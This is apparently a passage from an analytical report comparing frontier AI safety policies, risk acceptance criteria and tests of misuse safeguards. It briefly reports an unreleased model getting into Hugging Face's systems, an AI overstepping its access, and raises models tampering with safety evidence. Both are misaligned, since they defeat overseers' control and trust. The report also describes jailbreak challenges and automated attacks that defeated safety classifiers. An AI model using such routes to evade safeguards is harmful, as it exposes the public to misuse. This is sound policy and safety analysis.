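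Google's framework makes specific recommendations about security but is flexible about deployment. Version 3.1 gives each Critical Capability Level a recommended security level, based on the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Google recommends level 2+ for models that reach its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities.

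Google added Level 2+ to RAND's scale, with extra measures meant to deal with insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. Google therefore recommends more protection against a danger that Anthropic's standard partly excludes. But Google adopts only the goals of RAND's levels, not the concrete measures RAND lists. It can also accept a lower level, for instance if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

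Google's framework describes a deployment process in which staff develop a set of safeguards, test them and estimate the residual risk. An internal body then decides whether that risk is acceptable. After release, staff update the assessment as they learn from incidents. The framework gives examples of safeguards, including account moderation, user verification and bug bounties, but requires none of them.

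OpenAI organises its plan around claims that its safeguards should support. It might claim that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. For each route to severe harm, staff choose safeguards, a way to measure how well they work and the minimum result required. OpenAI gives examples but warns against reading them as a "definitive checklist".

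In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic welcomed the clearer structure but argued that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. This criticism is mostly fair. OpenAI requires staff to set minimum results, but they do so for each deployment, so outsiders cannot know those minimums in advance.

The plan was least detailed for the Critical tier. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that tier until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls, and it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. In August 2026 it had to specify those measures quickly for Astra, which it could no longer rule out as Critical in cybersecurity.

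OpenAI responded by isolating test environments, tightening limits on network access, strengthening protection for the weights and monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements and continued the rest. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still paused while staff moved them to more secure systems. It said the wider effort to secure its research systems had caused great cost and delay.

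OpenAI would have needed to improve its research security even with a finished plan, because it was also dealing with a breach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another of its unreleased models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

By September, OpenAI had defined two dangers that Critical safeguards must cover: people misusing the model, and the model taking harmful actions on its own. For accounts it considered higher-risk, OpenAI made Astra refuse a wider range of security requests. On 28 September, more than three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI was still working on a framework to document its newer practices, so the safeguards for this tier came before the full written plan.

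### One row of Anthropic's current table

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic puts its own plans beside its recommendations for the industry in a table with four thresholds: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types, AI systems that might commit sabotage, and automated research. This is the whole of the first row, in simpler words:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
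|---|---|---|
| A model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as the first ones, exemptions for trusted users, and security controls. Red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence track the danger from jailbreaks. Details may change, but the measures must stay at least as strong, and Anthropic will publish updates in its Risk Reports. It expects to meet the industry recommendation continuously but cannot guarantee this, because attackers adapt. | A developer should argue strongly that neither its products nor stolen weights will make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It will probably need limits on what the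 model does, or ways to detect and stop misuse quickly, and strong evidence that jailbreaks cannot reliably defeat them for long. It will probably also need precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside applications and software updates. |

Anthropic's plan names measures that already exist and sets a minimum for them. An outsider with access to the classifiers could test whether the current ones are as robust as those from 2025. The industry recommendation describes what a developer must show but does not specify the method. It also sets a lower standard for preventing theft, since its precautions against "opportunistic" theft resemble Anthropic's older second-level standard, while ASL-3 aims to stop most attackers.

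For automated research, Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry is stricter than its plan for itself. The recommendation calls for security roughly at RAND's level 4 and for controls that even the chief executive could not easily get around. The plan includes ambitious research projects on security, central records of all critical AI development work and systematic tests of its models' alignment. These steps are useful, but Anthropic does not promise that they will achieve the level of safety it recommends for everyone. Its main reason is that it does not want to be bound by requirements that competitors ignore.

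### Detailed plans and flexible ones

One important argument for detailed planning is that the ASL-3 protections were ready when Anthropic needed them. Anthropic had named most of the measures seven months earlier and could release Opus 4 with them in place. OpenAI had to do much of the equivalent work on the Critical tier while Astra was already in development. The comparison is rough because OpenAI faced a more capable model and a harder security problem, but knowing what to build must have helped Anthropic's staff.

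Detail also lets outsiders notice when a company does less than it planned. The restriction to biological weapons is easy to see because the October plan covered more. The same check would be difficult for Google's deployment safeguards, because many combinations of them would fit the framework.

The main danger of a detailed plan is that it may require the wrong measures. The October plan did not include Anthropic's limit on outgoing data, which may become one of the company's best defences against theft. The models the plan suggested for delayed monitoring would soon have been out of date. If the plan had been binding, staff might have spent time on old measures instead of better ones.

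A company can also satisfy a specific requirement without becoming much safer. In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic anticipated that about 5–10% of employees would work on security. It later reported 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent" roles. That figure is within the range, but it is weak evidence of how hard the model weights are to steal.

By 2026 Anthropic had moved towards flexibility. It said that it could not yet specify future tests or mitigations in much detail, and it called lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It preferred to specify the argument a developer should be able to make.

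This is convincing for some risks. A developer whose models do much of its safety research may have to consider whether those models have tampered with the evidence, and nobody has a standard set of controls for that. But security specialists already know many useful measures against theft by well-resourced attackers, and Anthropic could name more of them in advance. It had left this gap before, when version 2.2 required fourth-level protections for some thresholds but postponed explaining what they were.

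A standard based on arguments also needs someone to judge the arguments. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, a flexible standard gives the most freedom to the company assessing itself.

It is probably better to plan for the next tier in detail and for later tiers more generally, and to explain any changes to the plan publicly. Anthropic's plan held up well over seven months, but a good list would be much harder to write for a model several years away. The company already follows part of this approach in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Once a report describes a mitigation, Anthropic must either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes. This makes the company accountable for existing protections, but it doesn't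 make staff start early on new ones.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, to create that pressure. The Roadmap, introduced in February 2026, is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are supposed to be ambitious but achievable. Anthropic calls the Roadmap a "forcing function", meaning that making the goals public should help get safety work done even when it conflicts with commercial priorities.

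Anthropic gives the Roadmap to all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. It publishes a version with sensitive details removed and keeps old versions online, so readers can see how the goals have changed. It reports whether it has met each goal and then sets new ones. Its Risk Reports must also discuss any goals it missed or changed.

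Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot meet them. But the goals are not firm commitments, and the company grades its own progress. The pressure they create depends partly on how easily outsiders can tell when Anthropic has missed one.

Anthropic sets a demanding goal of this kind in the policy's summary of its plans. It wants its own red-teamers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes together. Outsiders could judge fairly well whether Anthropic had met this goal if it published what each group had found. The goal also lets staff choose their methods, so it is less rigid than a list of controls.

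The first goals Anthropic met were much easier. On 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after introducing the Roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had launched its ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both steps are useful, but neither reduces the risk from a model by itself. Anthropic then replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which should be a better test.

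Falling short also has milder consequences than it did under the older policy. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, Anthropic had to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level by other means. Now, if Anthropic misses a Roadmap goal, it has to explain the failure in its next Risk Report, but the missed goal does not by itself delay a model.

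## Setting the acceptable level of risk

Anthropic could meet every goal on its Roadmap and still not know whether the remaining risk is low enough. Knowing that a model has crossed a capability threshold doesn't settle this either, because the risk also depends on how many people try to misuse the model and what stops them.

Suppose that 1,000 people a year seriously try to carry out a biological attack that would kill at least 1,000 people, and that each has a 1 in 10 million chance of success. The yearly risk of a successful attack is then about 10 in 100,000. A model that makes each person five times as likely to succeed raises the risk to 50 in 100,000, an increase of 40 in 100,000. The increase would be only 4 in 100,000 if 100 people were trying, or if 1,000 were trying but safeguards kept nine in ten of them from getting the model's help. The risk added by the same model can therefore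 differ by a factor of ten, depending on how many people are trying and how many of them it helps.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies mostly set capability thresholds by asking whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. A risk acceptance criterion adds a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Without one, a developer may know that its classifiers block most dangerous requests but not whether that is enough.

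### A limit and a safety margin

In its simplest numerical form, a criterion looks like this:

estimated residual risk × safety factor ≤ limit

The residual risk here is the probability that a harm of at least a given size occurs within a set period, assuming the mitigations work as well as the developer expects. The safety factor is a number above 1 that creates the safety margin.

Suppose the limit on added risk is 10 in 100,000 a year, and the developer in the example whose safeguards deny help to nine people in ten estimates its added risk at 4. The model may be more helpful than the tests suggested, which could double the added risk to 8. Or the safeguards may stop only eight people in ten, which would also double it. The developer would stay within the limit with either mistake alone, but both together would bring the added risk to 16. To allow for both, it needs a safety factor of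 4, so its estimate must be no higher than 2.5.

The developer can also work backwards from the limit to a capability threshold. With the same safeguards and a safety factor of 4, the limit allows a model that makes each person up to 3.5 times as likely to succeed. Above that, the developer needs stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on those thresholds, which are easier to test. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines tiers by expected harm.

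A limit also needs a clear scope. A limit on harm within 12 months may leave out a weapons project that takes several years. A limit for one kind of danger should be stricter than a limit for all of them. For rocket launches, the United States once had separate limits of 0.00003 for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It replaced them with a single limit of 0.0001 for all three, which left the total almost unchanged. An AI company with separate limits for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control should likewise check their total.

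Setting an acceptable level of risk also requires deciding how much weight to give the size of the harm. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm. By that measure, a 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths equals a 1 in a million chance of 10 million deaths, because both amount to 10 expected deaths. Many people would consider the second much worse. Regulators more often set separate limits for different numbers of deaths, which lets them be stricter about the largest disasters.

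### Limits in nuclear power, aviation and other industries

Regulators in older industries publish numerical limits. These are some of the examples that Koessler and colleagues collected:

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million |
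| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

If a country's aircraft fly 10 million hours a year, the aviation limit of one failure per billion hours amounts to one failure a century.

The UK nuclear industry has two limits because it treats the risks between them differently. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the limits, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding protection until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under such a rule, an AI developer whose risk was between the limits would still have to add a second classifier if it would cut the risk substantially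 at little cost. Critics of ALARP call it vague and say it can discourage innovation.

The Swiss figure for unacceptable risk is 100,000 times stricter than the British one for the same number of deaths. The two cover different activities, but a gap that large suggests regulators have no agreed way to find the right number. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people already accept, for example by driving. The US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal, but AI has no equally obvious comparison.

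Older industries also differ in who chooses the limit. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in US aviation.

### Why AI companies rarely give numbers

The best reason not to give a number is that nobody can yet estimate most of these risks reliably. There have been few past incidents, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might attack. In the biological example, a company might measure the fivefold increase fairly well but have no idea whether 100 or 1,000 people are trying. That tenfold uncertainty alone is larger than the safety factor of 4.

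A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have different assessors judge separate steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to manipulate the final estimate.

The last difficulty is moral and political, because publishing a number requires a company to say openly what chance of mass death it will accept. But a company accepts some chance whenever it releases a dangerous model, even if it never publishes a figure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) says that developers across the industry define their tolerance implicitly through the mitigations they choose, in a way most outsiders cannot interpret. It recommends that companies state their tolerance explicitly and, in the long term,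 express it as probability times severity.

Expressing the acceptable level of risk as a number would let a company compare its biology risks with its cyber risks and spend its safety budget where it would help most. Like any requirement written in advance, a number would also be harder to relax once a model was ready to sell.

Researchers have made some progress on the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk of a particular attack when nobody uses a language model. It estimates each part of the scenario from historical rates, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much AI adds to the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine scenarios, from phishing to espionage. Cybercrime suits this approach because there are many past attacks to count. Loss of control has no comparable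 baseline, so a number for it would be much more speculative.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can create a false sense of precision. They also find no settled method for combining different risks into an overall judgment of a model, or even agreement on whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company that exceeded its limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This approach seems right for most AI risks, but it isn't a reason to withhold all figures. Even a rough figure, such as "below 1 in 10,000 a year", would give outsiders a specific claim to challenge.

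### Verbal standards

Most companies describe the acceptable level of risk in words rather than numbers, such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still called the standard for High models "super vague".

Two careful people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether a risk is "sufficiently small." One member of a safety committee might think that an added risk of 4 in 100,000 qualifies, and another might not. Neither could use the wording to show that the other is wrong.

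*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The reviewers objected that words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" leave too much to the company's discretion, and they found no acceptance criteria for misalignment. They asked for a maximum level of risk in each area, ideally stated in terms of probability and severity.

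A risk standard stated in words can be more useful if inspectors can check compliance with it. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), an inspector can name a protective measure that an operator left out and ask for evidence that it would have cost too much. OpenAI and Google could adopt a similar test without having to estimate the exact probability of a catastrophe.

### Weighing risk against benefit

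Another kind of criterion is whether the benefits are large enough to justify the risk. People accept risks from cars and medicines on similar grounds, and a model that speeds up medical research could save many lives. Anthropic uses a version of this criterion in its Risk Reports, each of which must explain whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks it has identified and, if so, why.

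But this test can permit risks that a fixed limit would rule out. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. If its contribution to medicine saves 2,000 lives a year, it passes the test, even though its risk is ten times the earlier limit of 10 in 100,000 a year. The people who might die in the disaster may not be the ones who get the medicines, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk.

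The benefits are also hard to measure. Maritime regulators borrowed a risk-to-benefit ratio from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues note that revenue may not reflect many of AI's benefits to society, such as basic scientific advances. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety decisions with this much uncertainty. Developers will also tend to overestimate the benefits of their own products. It is probably safer to weigh benefits only once the risk is below a fixed upper limit, as ALARP does with the costs of protection.

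### Marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk. Marginal risk is the difference a model makes compared with a baseline, such as a world without that model. The biological example used marginal risk, because its limit applied to the risk the model added, not to attacks that would have happened anyway.

It is often sensible to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a model with downloadable weights adds very little risk because it only copies abilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Restricting access to it would disadvantage legitimate users and hardly slow an attacker. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk, because a developer can compare people's performance with and without the model.

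The increase should still be an absolute amount rather than a percentage. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

#### Choosing the baseline

A company can compare its model with the technology of 2023, with its own previous model or with a competitor's latest one, and the results may differ greatly. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently say which comparison they use.

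Suppose each new model adds 2 in 100,000 to the yearly risk compared with the best model already available, and the limit on added risk is 10 in 100,000. Every release passes, but after ten releases the yearly risk has risen by 20 in 100,000. A company that measured from a world without modern AI would have seen that the sixth model exceeded the limit, bringing the total increase to 12 in 100,000. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this gradual increase a slippery slope and advises against comparing a new model with every model available, because some poorly protected ones are already widespread.

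#### Small additions and a large total

An early baseline does not solve the problem when many developers each create a separate risk. If ten companies each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a model and causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. With nine companies it would be 8.6%, so each adds just under one percentage point. If a rule allowed each company to add at most two percentage points, all ten would comply, but the total risk would be nearly five times that limit. To keep the total at 2%, each company would have to limit its own risk to about 0.2%.

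The post *Marginal risk is BS* compares AI developers to a laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and asks whether the laboratory should feel better because others are just as careless. In the comments, one reader argued that there are only three to ten leading AI developers, so each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply disputed this with the example of three developers that are each 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The reply is right, because the total chance is 99.2% with three developers and 96% with two, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. A developer's marginal risk therefore falls as the other developers become more dangerous, even if its own chance of causing a catastrophe stays the same.

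The case for comparing with competitors is somewhat better for misuse, because an attacker who can already use an unprotected model may gain little from another. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that this argument works only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt all three conditions, especially the last. They also point out that accidents, such as a model giving harmful health advice, are likely to increase with the number of people using poorly protected models.

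In October 2025, at least six of thirteen company policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. This would be strange in aviation, where a regulator would hardly let an airline relax its safety measures because a rival had more passenger deaths.

Marginal risk is useful for finding out what a model changes, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much risk the public should bear. That decision requires a limit on total risk, divided among developers, and no single company can impose such a limit on the others.

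#### Anthropic's approval rule

Anthropic answers that stopping alone might make things worse, since the least careful developers would then set the pace. This argument is serious, but it also favours the company's own business, so it needs more scrutiny than most, some of which Anthropic has built into its policy.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve each Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company also requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

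If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and mitigations with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In any case, it promises to say when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small.

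These rules make it harder to use the argument casually or to hide its use. But they do not cap absolute risk, so the board and the Trust could approve a decision however high the risk. Anthropic also decides for itself when marginal risk has played a "major" role.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out a formal procedure for accepting risk. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Code calls the companies that offer these models "providers".

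A provider first writes a framework that defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do. The provider may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For a model that OpenAI rates High, that tier is Critical. The provider can use a different kind of criterion if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the risks that the Code itself specifies. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* lists these as CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

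The framework must outline the mitigations that each tier would need. It must also include the provider's estimate of when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must explain its assumptions.

The provider then estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The Code accepts these estimates as numerical ranges or as words such as "moderate". The provider uses its criteria to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It has to justify why meeting these criteria would make the risk acceptable, so it can't declare a tier safe without giving reasons.

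It must also include a safety margin, which has to take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- The model may change, for instance by becoming more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, because the tests failed to bring out the model's full abilities or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before.
- The mitigations may fail if someone gets around them or turns them off.

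The two mistakes in the biological example belong to the second and third of these. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk, so a provider could choose a safety factor of 4 or of 1.2, as long as it defends the choice. Even so, the requirement goes beyond much current practice, since Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave out safety margins.

If the risk is acceptable, the provider may continue to develop, sell and use the model. If it isn't, or if the provider can foresee that it soon won't be, the provider must make the risk acceptable before going ahead. It must add safety or security mitigations, assess the risk again from the beginning and, as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it. The rule covers development as well as release, so it still applies if the provider keeps the model inside the company.

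The provider records its reasoning in a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. The report must include a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For example, if a provider argues that its model is safe because no one has found a universal jailbreak, it has to update the report when someone finds one. Even without such a discovery, it must generally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

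The Code contains one clear exception based on marginal risk. A provider does not have to meet the security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a provider may use similar comparisons to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

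The biggest weakness is that providers choose their own criteria. Two companies could both follow the Code and accept very different levels of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that criteria fixed in advance at least prevent a provider from adjusting its tolerance shortly before a release. This benefit is limited because a provider can still revise its framework. When it does, it must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the unredacted revised framework within five business days of confirming it.

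## Testing whether a mitigation is good enough

A developer has to find out whether its mitigations keep a model's risk below the limit it has set. Red-teamers can count the attacks a classifier blocks, but the developer then has to estimate real-world harm from that count.

### From test results to residual risk

Suppose 50 people or groups a year seriously attempt a particular kind of attack. Without the model, each has a 0.1% chance of success, for an average of 0.05 successful attacks a year. With an unprotected model, the chance rises to 0.5% and the average to 0.25. The model therefore adds an average of 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years.

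Safeguards that remove 90% of this uplift leave 0.02 extra attacks a year. If the limit is 0.01, they aren't good enough, and the developer needs safeguards that remove 95%. The general rule is:

share of uplift to remove = 1 − limit ÷ (attempts per year × increase in the chance of success)

Suppose the next model would raise the chance of success to 0.9%. Without safeguards, it would add 0.4 attacks a year, so staying within the same limit would require safeguards that remove 97.5% of the uplift. Safeguards that remove 95% were just sufficient for the old model, but they would leave the new one at twice the limit, even if nobody had found a new way around them.

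A safety factor of 2 halves the residual risk the developer can accept:

| | Current model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with the unprotected model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Extra attacks a year, unprotected | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Extra attacks a year if safeguards remove 90% of the uplift | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Share to remove for a limit of 0.01 | 95% | 97.5% |
| Share to remove with a safety factor of 2 | 97.5% | 98.75% |

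If 100 groups a year are trying instead of 50, that mistake alone uses up the whole margin.

The test results are uncertain too. Suppose red-teamers try 200 attacks and 4 succeed. The safeguards blocked 98%, but with so few successes, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 5%. Even if all 200 attacks failed, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, which is too high for the next model with a safety factor of 2. The developer would need about 240 failed attacks in a row to support a block rate of 98.75%. These estimates also assume that the tests resemble real attacks, but real attackers keep looking for weaknesses the tests missed.

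The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, from the research organisation SaferAI, expresses this relationship as pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator measures the danger, for example by a model's score on a test of dangerous ability, and a key control indicator measures the protection. The developer decides in advance that if the risk indicator reaches a certain value, the control indicator must reach a matching value to keep the risk within the developer's tolerance. In the example, a 0.5% chance of success would require safeguards that remove 95% of the uplift, and a 0.9% chance would require safeguards that remove 97.5%.

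Pairing the two indicators makes it clear when a safeguard has to improve, and an outsider can check both numbers. But each pair depends on assumptions that neither indicator measures. If the number of attempts doubled to 100, the current model would need 97.5% instead of 95%, even though its test scores and safeguards had not changed.

### How well classifiers have done in tests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check prompts and outputs as part of its ASL-3 protections, are probably the best-tested safeguards. In an automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the first generation cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, which Anthropic describes as blocking 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

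That happens to be the figure the current model needs in the example, but blocking 95% of attacks isn't the same as removing 95% of the uplift, because an attacker can try again. With 20 independent attempts at a 4.4% success rate, the chance that at least one works is about 59%. But a weapons project needs repeated help, so the human tests concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic first invited independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and none found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing for Anthropic to have sold it.

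Anthropic then opened a more practical version to the public in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the challenge, which used a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions, and four of them got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak.

The next generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), screens all traffic with classifiers that need little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

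This is only weak evidence that the new classifiers are harder to beat. If red-teamers found universal jailbreaks at the public challenge's average rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The two groups of red-teamers may also have differed in skill.

Hours of human effort are becoming a less useful measure of a defence's strength, because a defence that takes a person thousands of hours to beat may take much less effort once someone has automated the search for an attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has developed a fully automated attack that defeated the Constitutional Classifiers, and it believes this is the first automated attack to do so. The same attack also defeated one of OpenAI's input classifiers.

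UK AISI also tests Anthropic's safeguards directly, as does CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing. Anthropic gave both access to the classifiers' scores and, at critical times, kept in daily contact with them. Ordinary attackers don't have this help, so these tests are harder to withstand than most real attacks. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, that UK AISI finds new jailbreaks much more successfully than Anthropic's other sources do. A developer that relied only on its own staff and a bug bounty would therefore have overestimated its protection.

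#### Automated red-teaming against bug bounties

According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company used an automated red-teaming system to reach its Roadmap goal of outdoing its bug bounty participants. It reached the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

Anthropic compared the system with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered the same eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers, which made 24 combinations. The system did better than the best human submission in 23 of them and equalled it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

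The comparison was well designed in that the people and the system faced the same questions and classifiers. But it was narrower than the original goal, which also mentioned chemical weapons, and Anthropic judged the result itself. The company has promised a longer account but had published only a summary by 19 October.

A test that takes two days is very useful to a developer, because staff can repeat it for every new model and every change to a classifier. But if Anthropic's system beats hundreds of human participants so easily, then a classifier's surviving a bug bounty was never strong evidence that it was safe against a well-funded attacker with similar tools. This is less worrying if the system had information that outsiders lack.

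### False refusals and cost

A classifier that blocked every biology question would remove nearly all of the uplift in biology, along with nearly all of the benefit. Tests of a safeguard therefore also have to measure how many harmless requests it blocks and how much computing it uses.

On these measures, Anthropic's classifiers have improved a great deal. The first practical version increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a system that refuses 0.05% of real traffic and uses a fortieth of the computation of a baseline classifier that reads each question and answer together. On a service with 100 million requests a day, even that refusal rate would block 50,000 requests, presumably nearly all of them harmless.

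In a more extreme case, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its assessments showed that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). When a classifier flags a question, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which knows less biology. Anthropic expected many false alarms but thought that building a more precise classifier first would delay the launch by weeks or months.

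The broad classifier had its own safety margin, blocking not only harmful and ambiguous requests but also some that were very likely harmless but resembled dangerous ones. On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed this margin. In its tests, the change reduced the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

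Anthropic wrote that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and ambiguous research content. It said how much false alarms fell but not how many dangerous requests the classifier missed, and readers need both figures to judge whether the change was worthwhile. In the earlier example, cutting false refusals by 85% would not be worthwhile if the share of uplift removed fell from 97.5% to 95%, because the remaining risk would double.

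### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A developer can present its tests, assumptions and risk estimate together in a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do anything dangerous enough to need special safeguards. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has dangerous abilities and argues that the mitigations prevent their misuse.

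Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for an imaginary developer. They measure safeguards by the time an attacker loses, which avoids the problem with counting blocked attacks. The developer goes through these steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
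2. Red-teamers try to get the answers. The developer records how long they take and grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives.
3. The developer tests account bans separately. It doesn't ban the main red team but adds the delay a ban would have caused to their time. Another team measures that delay by trying to get around identity checks.
4. The developer combines the results into a curve of how much time an attacker must spend on evasion to get a given number of answers.
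5. An "uplift model" turns the curve into an estimate of yearly harm.

The uplift model calculates risk as follows:

risk = a × D × average of p(t)

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The average covers the different amounts of time attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model and subtracts the risk with no model.

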